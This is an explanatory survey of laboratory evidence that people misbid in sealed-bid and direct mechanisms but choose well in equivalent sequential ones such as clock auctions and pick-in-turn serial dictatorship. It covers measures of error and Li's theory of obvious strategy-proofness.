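# Why people misreport in direct mechanisms but choose well in equivalent sequential ones: the laboratory evidence

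## Two ways to run the same allocation rule

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies rules for deciding who gets what when the participants know things that the organiser does not. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a school board does not know which school each family likes best. Both need that information from people who might gain by distorting it. The rules they set up to do this are called a *mechanism*, which turns participants' actions into an allocation and, where there is money, payments. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

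An organiser can often run the same allocation rule in two formats. In a *direct mechanism*, such as a sealed-bid auction, each participant reports her preferences or value once, at the same time as the others. In a *sequential mechanism*, such as an auction with a rising price, participants act in turn or repeatedly, and their choices determine the outcome. For many rules, standard theory predicts the same result in both formats, but laboratory subjects often misreport in the direct version and choose well in the sequential one. Experimenters have measured this gap since the 1980s and still disagree about its cause.

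The theoretical prediction relies on dominant strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what a participant will do at every point where she might have to act. A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, so a participant who has one doesn't need to predict their behavior. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if it gives every participant a dominant strategy, which in a direct mechanism is to report truthfully.

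The revelation principle, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard first formulated in 1973 and the economist Roger Myerson later extended to mechanisms with several stages, links the two formats. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only her own. Under the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. If the original strategies were dominant, truthful reporting is dominant too.

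To prove this, suppose the organiser asks each participant for her preferences and then plays the strategy that someone with those preferences would have used in the original mechanism. If a participant lies, the organiser plays the strategy of someone with different preferences. She could have played that strategy herself in the original mechanism and would have done no better with it than with her own, so she cannot gain by lying.

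This made a very large problem manageable. A researcher looking for the best rule could search only direct mechanisms and then "translate back" the best one, as the Academy puts it, into something more realistic. Much of the field skipped the second step. Bó and Hakimov (2020) observe in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* that the vast majority of the literature considers only direct mechanisms. The principle assumes that the choice of format is harmless. It shows that the truth is a best report, but not whether people will recognise this as readily on a form as in a step-by-step procedure.

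### A sealed bid and a rising clock

The standard test case is an auction with *private values*, where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her and nothing the others know would change that value. Experimenters assign these values, for example by telling a subject that the prize will pay her 50 if she wins, so that winning at a price of 40 earns her 10. Because they know what the prize is worth to each subject, they can also tell a mistake from a preference.

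In the *sealed-bid second-price auction*, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder with a value of 50 is deciding whether to bid 45, 50 or 60. Of her rivals' bids, only the highest affects her earnings. Her earnings are as follows.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid 40 | Highest rival bid 47 | Highest rival bid 55 | Highest rival bid 70 |
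|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 3 | −5 | 0 |

If the highest rival bid is 40, all three bids win and pay 40, because her own bid doesn't affect the price she pays. If it is 70, all three lose. If it is 55, the bids of 45 and 50 lose, which costs her nothing, while the bid of 60 wins a prize worth 50 at a price of 55. In all three cases, bidding 45 does as well as bidding 50. It does worse only when the highest rival bid falls between the two. If that bid is 47, for example, bidding 45 makes her miss a prize she could have won at a profit of 3.

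Two bids give different results only when the highest rival bid falls between them. Raising her bid above 50 therefore adds only wins at prices above 50, and lowering it below 50 gives up only wins at prices below 50. So bidding 50 is never worse than any other bid, and she can work this out without any idea of how the others bid.

In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises, bidders quit for good when they wish, and the last one left wins at the current price. The same bidder plans to quit at 50. If her most persistent rival quits at 40, the clock stops there and she earns 10. If that rival would have stayed until 55 or 70, she quits first and earns nothing. These payoffs match the row for a sealed bid of 50. Mistakes also have the same effects in both auctions. If she is willing to stay until 60 and her last rival quits at 55, she wins at 55 and loses 5. If she leaves at 45 when that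 rival would have quit at 47, she forgoes 3. The payoffs match because the clock stops when the second-to-last bidder leaves, so the winner pays the runner-up's limit, as in the sealed-bid auction.

### A submitted list and a turn to pick

The same thing can happen when participants make no payments. In a *serial dictatorship*, each participant in turn receives their favourite of the remaining objects, in a fixed or random order. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) ran this rule both ways with groups of four subjects and four money prizes. For example, the prizes might be $1.25, $1.00, $0.50 and $0.

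In the direct version, all four participants submit a ranking at once. A computer then goes through them in order of priority and gives each the highest prize on her list that is still available. If the first participant has taken $1.25, the second gets $1.00 whether she ranks the prizes truthfully or swaps the top two. If the first has mistakenly taken $0.50, the second gets $1.25 with a truthful list but only $1.00 with the swapped one. Her list can't change what the first participant takes, and ranking truthfully always gets her the best of the remaining prizes.

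In the sequential version, she waits until her turn, sees which three prizes remain and takes one. If she takes the largest, she gets the prize the truthful list would have given her.

### What "equivalent" means

Economists describe pairs like these as equivalent, but the word covers three relations of different strength.

The strictest kind of equivalence is *full equivalence*, which holds when two mechanisms have the same *reduced normal form*. A game's normal form lists every participant's strategies and the outcome of every combination. The reduced normal form merges strategies that always lead to the same outcome. Fully equivalent mechanisms therefore offer people the same options with the same consequences. For example, a clock auction that hides rivals' exits is fully equivalent to the sealed-bid second-price auction. While the price rises, a bidder learns only that the auction is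 still running, so her whole plan is one number, the price at which she will quit. That number plays the same role as her bid in the sealed-bid auction.

The organiser still has to choose between fully equivalent mechanisms. As Li remarks, a single normal form usually has many step-by-step versions, and mechanism design seldom offers a general reason to prefer one. When a bidder in a clock auction faces a price of 48, only the cases in which the auction has lasted that long are still relevant. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the reduced normal form does not show this narrowing. Obvious dominance, the theory built to explain why people choose better in the sequential version, depends on it.

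A looser relation is *equivalence under truthful play*. Both versions give the same outcome when everyone follows their true preferences, and truthful play is dominant in both, but the sequential version allows strategies that have no counterpart in the direct one. The clock in Li's experiment displayed the number of bidders still active, so a bidder could plan to quit as soon as the first rival did, which she could not do with a sealed bid. Li therefore calls the two auctions equivalent only for cut-off strategies, in which a bidder fixes a quitting price and ignores everything else. With private values, the extra strategies don't help her, because the prize is worth the same to her however many people want it.

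Picking in turn also adds strategies. A participant who knows she is second of four will face one of four possible menus, each with one prize missing. She can choose any of three prizes from each menu, so she has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible plans. There are 24 ways to rank four prizes, but only the top two entries can affect what the second participant gets, so lists produce just 12 different plans. No ranking produces the other 69, which include plans to take $1.00 when the $0.50 prize is missing but $1.25 when the worthless prize is missing.

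The weakest relation is *equivalence in equilibrium*. Truthful play again produces the same outcome in both versions, but in the sequential version it is only an equilibrium, so it is best provided the others also play truthfully. The main example is *deferred acceptance*, which is used to assign school places. Students apply to schools, each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, and rejected students apply elsewhere until there are no more rejections. In the direct version, a computer carries out these steps from submitted rankings, and truthful ranking is dominant for the students. In the sequential version, a student picks one school from a menu and, if that school rejects her, picks again from a smaller menu. Bó and Hakimov call picking one's favourite from every menu the *straightforward strategy*, and say that a mechanism "sequentializes"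 a rule if straightforward play by everyone produces the rule's outcome, as it does for deferred acceptance. Straightforward play is not dominant here, but it is a "perfect ex-post equilibrium", meaning that at every point it is a best choice whatever the others' preferences are, as long as they also play straightforwardly.

A smaller case makes it easier to see how dominance gets lost. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) studies two people who divide 20 units of something, such as hours of work. Each starts with 20 points and loses one for every unit between her share and her preferred amount. Under the *uniform rule*, if both report 10 or less, or both report 10 or more, each gets 10. Otherwise the person whose report is closer to 10 gets what she reported, and the other gets the rest. When they report simultaneously, reporting one's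 true preferred amount is a dominant strategy.

Now suppose they report one after the other, and the second person sees the first report. The first person prefers 5. If the second would answer a report of 5 with 8, but a report of 4 with 16, the first person gets 10 units and 15 points by telling the truth, and 4 units and 19 points by reporting 4. A second person who responds this way may be confused or spiteful, but a dominant strategy has to be best even against such people, and the first person has no such strategy in the sequential version. Simultaneous reporting protects her because nobody can react to her report.

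The grade of equivalence limits what an experimenter can conclude from a difference in behaviour. If subjects do better on a clock that hides exits than with sealed bids, the cause must be how they encountered and worked through the options, because the strategic problem is otherwise the same. If the clock shows exits, subjects may also have learned from watching others leave, copied them, or felt reassured by the presence of other bidders. An experimenter cannot separate these effects from any benefit of deciding step by step by comparing the two formats alone.

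The two versions are equivalent only in equilibrium, so a first mover who misreports because she distrusts the second may be acting reasonably. A low rate of truthful play in the sequential version is therefore weak evidence of confusion. A high rate is more informative, because if people are more truthful in the version where truth is not dominant, dominance can hardly be guiding their choices. Bó and Hakimov base their own explanation on this point.

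### Counting mistakes

Showing that people err more in one format requires a measure of error that works in both, and the obvious measures do not. In an auction, the natural measure is the distance between bid and value. Experimenters usually take the absolute distance, because otherwise a bid 10 too high and a bid 10 too low would give an average error of zero.

The first difficulty in comparing the two formats is that a clock auction ends when the last rival quits, so nobody observes the price at which the winner would have quit. If a bidder with a value of 50 was ready to stay in until 90 but won at 40, the clock data would not show her mistake, whereas a sealed-bid auction would have recorded her bid of 90. Li therefore compares the second-highest bid with the second-highest value, which both formats reveal. The difference is the gap between the actual closing price and the price that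 would have resulted if everyone had played the dominant strategy. As a check, he also adds up the distance between each bidder's bid and her own value, leaving out the highest bidder in both formats.

The price-based measure can miss errors. If two bidders with values of 50 and 48 bid 48 and 50, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value, so the measured error is zero even though both misbid and the bidder with the lower value won. Leaving out the highest bidder also hides errors, because people who bid far too much tend to be the highest bidders.

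The range of possible errors may differ too. Li's sealed bids could be anything from $0 to $150, while the clock started at the highest multiple of $25 below a component shared by all four bidders' values. If that component was $70 and a bidder's value was $80, the clock started at $50. She could then underbid by at most $30 on the clock, but by as much as $80 in a sealed bid. Unless the analyst corrects for this, it can account for part of a difference in average distance.

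When bids must be made in coarse steps, the best bid may differ from the bidder's value. In Zhang's example, a bidder values the prize at $3.50, bids must be whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. Her dominant bid is $4. If she bid $3 and a rival also bid $3, she would miss a 50-cent profit. A measure of error based on the distance between bid and value would record a 50-cent error even when she makes the best bid. The problem is small with the 25-cent steps common in these experiments.

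Mistakes in lists and picks can be measured by counting either wrong reports or wrong outcomes. A list that swaps the top two prizes is wrong, but it does no harm if either prize is gone by the time the computer reaches that list. A wrong pick always leaves the picker with a worse prize than they could have had. The share of wrong lists is therefore higher than the share of people harmed by their lists, while for picks the two shares are the same.

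A pick also provides less information than a ranking. Someone who ranked four prizes at random would get the whole list right one time in 24, while someone who picked at random from three remaining prizes would be right one time in three, and the last person to pick has only one prize left and can't make a mistake. Comparing the share of wrong lists with the share of wrong picks is therefore biased against lists. Li corrects for this by imputing a pick from each list, the highest-ranked prize still available at that person's turn, and counting an error only if a better prize was available. In his experiment, 29 percent of the lists contained a mistake, but only 18 percent of the imputed picks were wrong in the first five rounds and 11 percent in the last five.

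Another measure is how often all four participants in a game end up with the prizes that dominant play would have given them. This measure is comparable across the two formats because four people ranking at random and four people picking at random would both reach that allocation one time in 24.

However, people can reach the right allocation without reporting truthfully. Suppose that, under the uniform rule, a person prefers 3 units and her partner reports 13. Any report from 0 to 7 gives her 7 units, the same as a truthful report would. Brown and colleagues found that subjects who reported simultaneously often reached the right allocation through reports that were not dominant. That may satisfy an organiser who cares about the allocation, but it is weak evidence that people understood the rule.

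When a sequential mechanism calls on the same person many times, an experimenter can count either correct decisions or subjects who make every decision correctly, and the two measures can give very different results. A subject who decides correctly 95 percent of the time, independently at each step, gets through ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. In a clock auction, a bidder may make dozens of decisions, nearly all of them easy because the price is still far below her value. Almost any bidder will then get a high share of them right, so the price at which she quits is better evidence of whether she knew what to do.

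## Sealed bids against a rising clock: the auction experiments from 1980 to 2017

Coppinger, Smith and Titus (1980), in *Incentives and Behavior in English, Dutch and Sealed-Bid Auctions*, gave subjects cash values for a prize and ran several kinds of auction with them. These included the sealed-bid second-price auction and the oral English auction, in which bidders call out rising offers until nobody will go higher. William Vickrey had argued in 1961 that these two formats should produce the same prices. The data did not contradict his predictions about the average price or its spread, and the experimenters concluded that the two formats "appear to be isomorphic", meaning that people behaved as though they were the same auction.

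How much this result reveals about people's understanding depends on whether the rules let them bid above their values. Kagel and Levin (1993) point out in *Independent Private Value Auctions* that Cox, Roberson and Smith prohibited such bids in a 1982 study, which reported that second-price bidders converged on the dominant strategy. Smith also worked on the 1980 study, but it is uncertain whether its subjects faced the same ban.

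If bids above value were banned, the agreement between the formats means little. Suppose a bidder with a value of 50 thinks that a higher bid is always better. Under the ban she bids 50, the most the rules allow, which happens to be her dominant strategy. The price can't rise above the second-highest value however confused the bidders are, so the experiment can only detect bids that are too low. But in most later laboratory experiments, people who misbid in second-price auctions usually bid too high.

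### The gap appears

Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, reported the difference between sealed-bid and clock auctions that later researchers tried to explain. Their subjects had affiliated private values, meaning that a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. Affiliation doesn't change the dominant strategy.

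Affiliated values, which tend to move together, give more people a reason to bid carefully. Li, who later used them too, notes that when values are independent, bidders with values near the extremes have weak incentives. Someone who draws a very low value will almost certainly lose, so her exact bid hardly matters. If values are affiliated, her rivals probably have low values too, and her bid may decide who wins.

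EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, a page in an online economics handbook, describes the procedures. In the sealed-bid auctions, the experimenters collected the bids, wrote them on a blackboard from highest to lowest, and posted the winner's profit. In the clock auctions, the price rose in small steps at fixed intervals, and the experimenters kept announcing how many bidders remained.

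Prices in the second-price auctions persistently exceeded the prediction, by about 11 percent on average. In the clock auctions, prices soon matched it closely. According to Kagel and Levin, clock bidders also overbid at first but settled on the dominant strategy after a few rounds. The clock therefore made the right choice easy to learn, though not clear to everyone from the start. The sealed-bid subjects did not learn it even with all the bids on the blackboard.

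Kagel, Harstad and Levin attributed the difference to the information that bidders receive in each format. When a sealed bidder goes above her value, the extra wins are all at prices above her value, which they called "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure" in a passage that Li quotes. The bidder may believe that the higher bid improves her chance of winning at no real cost, since she will pay only the second-highest bid. On the clock, she can compare the current price with her value at every step. EconPort adds that because the steps are small, she has a chance to notice that she has gone too far before it costs her anything.

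A plan to overbid has the same consequences in both formats, so this explanation can't rest on payoffs alone. The formats differ in how often people act on the plan. Suppose a bidder with a value of 50 is willing to go to 60, and her strongest rival stops at 40. In a sealed-bid auction she bids 60 and wins, so overbidding seems to have worked. In a clock auction she also wins, but she never has to decide whether to stay in past 50. A sealed bidder therefore overbids in every round, usually without losing money as a result, while a clock bidder overbids only in rounds where the price has passed her value and staying in can no longer earn her anything.

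The statistical evidence was thin. According to Li, the 1987 comparison used two groups of subjects for each format. Members of a group see and react to one another's bids, so repeated auctions within a group are not independent observations. Even if the format made no difference, the two sealed-bid groups would have the two highest average prices one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two groups from four.

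### Who overbids, and why they continue

Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiment provides more detail on what goes wrong with sealed bids, although it included no clock auctions. They recruited business and economics students at the University of Houston and drew each subject's value independently, between $0 and $28.30. Subjects began with $10 to cover possible losses. After each auction, they saw every bid next to the bidder's value, without names.

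In the second-price auctions with five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent were within five cents of it, and 6 percent were below. With ten bidders, the figures were 58, 33 and 10 percent. Bids rose almost one for one with values, as if people were adding a fixed amount to their value. Kagel and Levin estimated this markup at about a dollar on average, although such estimates changed a good deal depending on which values were included.

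The steady markup helps to rule out the explanation that people overbid when they expect to lose in order to make the winner pay more. If that were the motive, people with low values should overbid the most because they would risk the least, but Kagel and Levin found that overbidding did not depend on the value drawn.

Practice did not help much either. Only 2 of the 21 subjects finished their series with five or more consecutive bids exactly equal to their values. Subjects who lost money showed no sign of then switching to bidding their values for the rest of the session.

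Each bidder also rarely lost money. In the five-bidder auctions, the winner lost money about 25 percent of the time. Since only one bidder in five wins, a given bidder lost money in about 5 percent of rounds, compared with 2.6 percent in the ten-bidder auctions. Someone who believed that a high bid was a cheap way to win would see this belief confirmed in about three-quarters of her wins.

Kagel and Levin also compared the second-price auction with two other sealed-bid rules. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays her own bid, and fewer than 1 percent of bids were above value. In a *third-price auction*, which exists only in laboratories, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and in equilibrium people should bid above their values. Between 85 and 90 percent of bids were above value. Sealed bidders were therefore responding to the pricing rule in roughly the right direction.

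In first-price auctions, sealed bidders almost never went above their values. Winning with such a bid always means a loss, as does winning a clock auction at a price above one's value. This pattern fits the idea that people overbid when the rules separate the bid from the price. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because a first-price bidder must also bid below her value to make any profit, and that alone would keep most bids down.

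Kagel and Levin attribute the difference between sealed bids and clocks partly to the certain loss and partly to what psychologists call *response mode effects*, in which people answer the same question differently depending on the form their answer must take. They also use the clock results to argue against the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning. Such people should also stay in too long on a clock, unless they somehow enjoy winning more with sealed bids.

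Experience outside the laboratory changes the kind of mistakes bidders make more than it eliminates them. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2004), in *Behavior in Second-Price Auctions by Highly Experienced eBay Buyers and Sellers*, ran sealed-bid second-price auctions over the internet with people who had taken part in many eBay auctions. They were no more likely to overbid than to underbid, but they still tended not to bid their values.

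### A larger comparison

When Li ran his experiment in August 2015, there was still little evidence comparing the two formats directly. The largest earlier comparison he knew of that used the same subject pool and distribution of values for both was in Harstad's 2000 study, with five second-price groups and three clock groups. Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and divided them into 36 groups of four, 18 for each format. Each group stayed together and played ten rounds, giving 180 auctions per format.

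To make values affiliated, Li set each bidder's value as the sum of a common draw between $10 and $110 and a private draw between $0 and $20. Subjects saw only their own totals. If the common draw was $60, the four values might be $63, $68, $74 and $79. If all four bidders played their dominant strategies, the bidder at $79 would win, pay $74 and earn $5. On average, the winner would earn $4, because four random draws divide a $20 range into five gaps of equal average size, and the winner earns the gap between the top two values.

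Sealed bidders had 90 seconds to enter a bid and could revise it as often as they liked. Clock auctions took 113 seconds on average. After each round, subjects in both formats saw the result, their own profit, the winner's profit and the bids in descending order. The instructions did not mention dominant strategies or advise subjects on how to bid.

The table shows the average gap, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, first ignoring the sign and then keeping it. In the signed average, a positive number means prices were too high. The "plus X" auctions are a variant that the same groups played afterwards.

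| Auction | Rounds | Size of error, sealed | Size of error, clock | Signed error, sealed | Signed error, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 | −1.59 | +0.58 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 | +4.22 | +0.78 |
| Plus X | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 | +1.62 | +0.15 |
| Plus X | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 | +2.97 | +0.02 |

Error sizes differ significantly between formats in all four rows. In the standard auctions, sealed-bid errors were about two and a half times as large as clock errors at first and almost three times as large later. Even in the last five rounds, the average sealed-bid error was larger than the $4 a winner could expect to earn. Clock auctions were also 31 percentage points more likely to close within $2 of the predicted price.

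Li also compared individual bids with bidders' values, leaving out the highest bidder, and found a similar pattern. In the first five rounds, bids differed from values by about $12 on average in the sealed-bid auction and by a little over $3 in the clock auction. In the last five rounds, the differences were about $5 and $1.60.

Random slips can't easily account for this pattern. A clock bidder makes many decisions in a single auction, and each is a chance to quit by mistake. Li simulated models in which people make errors independently at each decision, and make an error less often the more it would cost them. At every level of accuracy he tried, the simulated bidders made larger errors on the clock than with sealed bids, mostly because they left too early. His real clock bidders did not systematically leave too early.

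Several theories of limited strategic thinking also fail to predict the gap. In *level-k* models, for example, people choose a best response to an oversimplified guess about how others will behave. Bidding one's value is a best response to any guess, so such people should bid correctly in both formats.

### Learning to bid too high

In the sealed-bid auctions, the average size of the pricing error fell from $8.04 in the early rounds to $4.99 in the later ones, the only statistically significant improvement in any of the four auction formats. But prices in the later rounds were $4.22 too high on average, far more than chance would explain. Early prices were $1.59 too low on average, which is well within the range of chance, so there is no firm evidence that people generally started by underbidding.

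Together, the two averages show that in the first five rounds, prices that were too low contributed about $4.80 to the average error of $8.04, and prices that were too high contributed about $3.20. In the last five rounds, prices that were too low contributed only about 40 cents, and prices that were too high contributed about $4.60. All of the improvement therefore came from errors on the low side, which almost disappeared. The groups varied enough that the increase on the high side could be noise.

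Kagel and Levin's account of weak feedback may explain why early errors went in both directions and later errors were mostly too high, though Li did not test this. A bidder who starts too low and raises her bid will win more often and earn more, at least until she reaches her value. This gives her some evidence that bidding higher works but little evidence of when to stop, because a bid moderately above her value will still usually win at a profit or lose at no cost.

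Clock bidders had less room to underbid, which may have contributed to the gap in the early rounds, when many sealed-bid prices were too low. This cannot explain much of the gap in the later rounds, when nearly all of the sealed-bid error came from prices that were too high, because both formats had the same upper limit of $150.

Two features of the design might have encouraged high bids. Li paid everyone at least the $20 participation fee, even if they had lost money overall, so a subject who was already behind had less to fear from another loss. But the same rule applied to clock bidders, who did not overbid much. Sealed bidders also saw the winner's bid after each round, which a clock auction cannot reveal. If the winner had bid $90, paid $60 and made a profit, the others might have decided to bid more aggressively.

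Bidding one's value is dominant in a single auction, but when the same four people meet ten times, a bidder could in principle bid low in the hope that the others will do the same. Li, like earlier experimenters, therefore has to assume that his subjects treated each round separately. Such cooperation would have lowered prices, but prices in the later sealed-bid rounds were high. A single auction among strangers would avoid the problem, but Li's later one-shot sessions, run at higher stakes, used only the serial dictatorship, so his auction results have no such check.

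### An auction nobody had seen before

People may do better in clock auctions simply because they have seen rising-price auctions before. To test this, Li had each group play ten more rounds under a less familiar rule. The computer drew an amount X between $0 and $3 and revealed it only after the auction. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest bid by more than X, and she paid the second-highest bid plus X. Otherwise nobody won.

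Bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy. Suppose a bidder values the prize at $50 and X turns out to be $2. If the highest rival bid is $47, she wins at $49 and earns $1. If the highest rival bid is $49, the price would be $51, and by bidding $50 she avoids paying it. X in effect raises the highest rival bid by an unknown amount, and she doesn't need to know the raised bid to choose her own.

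In the clock version, once only one bidder was left, the price rose by another X and then stopped. If she was still in, she won at the final price. To keep the last two bidders from knowing when this stage had begun, the screen showed only that "1 or 2" bidders were active. As in the ordinary clock auction, each bidder should stay in as long as the price is below her value.

The gap remained, with sealed-bid errors more than twice as large as clock errors in the first five rounds and nearly three times as large in the last five. Clock auctions were also 28 percentage points more likely to close within $2 of the predicted price. On average, bidders again overbid in the sealed-bid auctions, this time from the first rounds, and showed almost no bias in the clock auctions.

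This is good evidence against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, since nobody could have known the plus-X rules from everyday life. But every group had just played ten rounds of the standard auction in the same format, clock or sealed-bid. Subjects carried habits from the first auction into the second, which may be why sealed-bid errors in the first five plus-X rounds, at $3.99, were half as large as at the start of the standard auctions, even though the new rule was harder to understand. If familiarity had made the ordinary clock easier to learn, some of that advantage could also have carried over to the plus-X clock.

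### Several differences at once

Li's experiment makes it very hard to attribute the gap to a few unusual groups of subjects. Subjects from the same pool, with values drawn in the same way, came much closer to the predicted prices in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. It is less clear which feature of the clock helped them, because replacing a sealed bid with a clock changes several things at once.

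A sealed bidder has to choose a number, while a clock bidder answers a yes-or-no question at each price. The clock bidder also sees a price next to her value throughout the auction, which might draw her attention to the right comparison even if she had to choose her limit in advance. And she sees how many rivals remain, which might influence when she leaves.

The clock's starting price also gives bidders some information. A bidder in Li's experiment with a value of $80 knows that the common draw was between $60 and $80. The clock always starts below the common draw, so if it starts at $75, she learns that her private draw was below $5 and that she probably has one of the lowest values in the group. This should not affect her strategy. But a sealed bidder who doesn't recognise the dominant strategy may try to guess what the others will bid, and she has less information to base her guess on.

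Three explanations predict the same result in these experiments. Kagel, Harstad and Levin credit the clock's running price and the immediate prospect of a loss. Li's theory of obvious dominance credits the chance to decide step by step, without working through hypothetical cases. People may instead have learned mainly by watching others leave, since the clocks in both experiments showed how many bidders remained. The plus-X clock does not rule this out, because it concealed only the exit that left one bidder and still showed the earlier ones. A sealed-bid auction that displayed a rising price after people had committed to their bids would help separate the first two explanations, because it would keep the running price but remove the step-by-step choice.

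## Obvious dominance, the theory built to explain the gap

A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to compare bidding 50 with bidding 60 for each possible rival bid to see that 50 is at least as good. She can skip this comparison in a clock auction. Li turned this difference into a definition that applies to any game played in steps and uses only the standard description of a game.

### The worst case against the best case

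Take two strategies, S and S′, and find the earliest points where they part. These are the points that a participant could reach under either strategy and where the two prescribe different actions. Let x stand for everything she doesn't know at such a point, including the others' moves, past and future, and any chance events. Only those x that are consistent with her having reached the point count. Let u(S, x) be her payoff from S in that case. S is *obviously dominant* if, for every alternative S′ and at every earliest point where the two part,

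min u(S, x) over all x ≥ max u(S′, y) over all y.

Ordinary dominance requires only that u(S, x) ≥ u(S′, x) for every x, with the same x on both sides. In Li's condition, x and y vary separately, so the worst outcome of S must be at least as good as the best outcome of S′, even if those outcomes could never arise from the same behaviour by the others. This test is stricter, so every obviously dominant strategy is also dominant.

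The table applies it to a bidder with a value of 50. In the clock auction, the recommended strategy is to stay in until the price reaches 50 and then leave.

| Decision | Recommended choice | Worst it can bring | Best the alternative can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | Bid 50 | 0, by losing | 50, by bidding 60 and winning at a price of 0 |
| Clock at 20 | Stay, and leave at 50 | 0, by leaving at 50 | 0, by leaving now |
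| Clock at 48 | Stay, and leave at 50 | 0, by leaving at 50 | 0, by leaving now |
| Clock at 50 | Leave | 0 | 0, by staying and winning at once |

The sealed bid fails the test because 0 is less than 50. If her rivals bid nothing, a bid of 50 would also have earned her 50, but the test doesn't use that fact. The sealed bid fails in the same way against a bid of 45, or any other bid that might win.

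In the clock auction, the recommended strategy passes the test at every price up to 50. A plan to leave at 45 differs from that strategy only once the price reaches 45, so the bidder compares the two at that point, where leaving brings 0 for certain. The definition doesn't cover prices above 50, because a bidder who follows the strategy never sees them. A bidder who has stayed too long can still make the same comparison, since winning at 55 would cost her 5 and leaving would cost her nothing.

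The clock auction is therefore *obviously strategy-proof*, while the sealed-bid auction is only strategy-proof. Similarly, when participants don't know their place in the order, serial dictatorship is obviously strategy-proof if they pick in turn but only strategy-proof if they submit ranked lists. A truthful list might get someone her third-favourite prize if she is late in the order, while a list that swaps her top two might get her second-favourite if she is early. When she picks in turn, she is certain to get the best remaining prize by taking it. The revelation principle fails for obvious dominance because turning a clock auction into a sealed-bid one preserves the dominant strategy but makes it harder to recognise.

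### A participant who cannot match cases

Li's first theorem connects the definition to a specific mental limitation. Someone with this limitation knows every outcome that each of her possible plans could lead to, but not which behaviour by the others leads to which outcome. She therefore can't reason that "if bidding 60 would win at 40, bidding 50 would win at 40 too".

Li illustrates this with a choice between two actions, L and R. L leads to the participant's favourite or third-favourite outcome, and R to her second- or fourth-favourite, depending on what another player does. In the first game, if the other player makes one move, L gives her favourite outcome and R her second-favourite. If he makes his other move, L gives her third-favourite and R her fourth-favourite. L is therefore always better. The second game swaps R's two outcomes, so L is worse when it gives her third-favourite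 outcome, because R would give her second-favourite. Someone who knows only which outcomes can follow each action cannot tell the two games apart, so she cannot be sure that L is best in the first.

Li defines an *experience* as the sequence of decision points a participant has met and the actions she took there. A participant cannot distinguish two games if her decision points and actions in one can be matched one-to-one with those in the other, so that an experience is possible in one game exactly when the matching experience is possible in the other, and the same outcomes can follow both. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when the corresponding strategy is dominant in every game she cannot distinguish from the real one.

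The full proof is in Li (2019), *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. It constructs a misleading game whenever the worst-against-best test fails. In the auction, this would be a game in which a bid of 50 almost always meets a rival bid of 70, while a bid of 60 almost always meets rivals who bid nothing. The bidder should bid 60 in this game, and she can't rule it out because every outcome of the real auction remains possible. Conversely, if some indistinguishable game gives her a reason to depart from the strategy, then the better outcome from departing and the worse outcome from following it are both possible at the corresponding point in the real game, so the test fails there too.

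Some such confusions are plausible. In both second-price and third-price auctions, a bidder either wins at a price no higher than her bid or pays nothing. Li notes that someone who mistakes a second-price auction for a third-price one has a reason to bid above her value, as bidders did in Kagel and Levin's third-price auctions. This mistake is about the rules, whereas people in level-k models misjudge only one another.

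The theorem also means that a participant can recognise an obviously dominant strategy from a partial description of the rules. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, gives the example of the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 auction of radio spectrum. In one part, television stations received falling offers to give up their broadcast rights. The Commission used an algorithm to decide which stations it could keep on the air without interference, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million potential conflicts. Most stations could not have checked the algorithm, but they could still see that they should accept each offer above what staying on the air was worth to them and quit once the offers fell below it.

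Distrust of the organiser could produce a similar gap. Li proved that an allocation rule has an obviously strategy-proof version exactly when the organiser can carry it out by promising each participant only things that participant can observe. A bidder who submits a sealed bid of 50 can't see whether the seller has invented a rival bid of 49. In a clock auction, a bidder who values the item at 50 does best to stay until the price reaches 50, even if some rivals are fictitious. But distrust is a poor explanation for the most common error. A bidder who expects the seller to push the price up to her bid should bid below her value, and laboratory bidders usually bid above it.

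### Why the theory singles out clocks

Obvious dominance severely restricts the formats an organiser can use to allocate a single object for money. Li proved this for *binary allocation problems*, where each participant is either in or out of the allocation and may pay or receive money. These problems include auctions, procurement contracts and yes-or-no decisions about a public project.

A numerical example shows the main step of the proof. Suppose that at some point in an auction, a bidder with a value of 50 could still win at a price of 40, a bidder with a value of 60 could still lose, and the two would act differently. If the second bidder follows her own strategy, her worst outcome is 0. If she imitates the first, she might win at 40 and earn 20, so her own strategy is not obviously dominant. Bidders who could still either win or lose must therefore all act alike. An auctioneer can separate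 bidders only by letting some of them settle their own outcome, usually by leaving. A sealed-bid auction violates this condition from the start, because bidders reveal different values while any of them might still win or lose.

The price also can't fall. If a clock at 51 could later drop to 40, a bidder with a value of 50 would earn 0 by leaving and might earn 10 by staying, so she would have to estimate the chance of a drop before ruling out staying.

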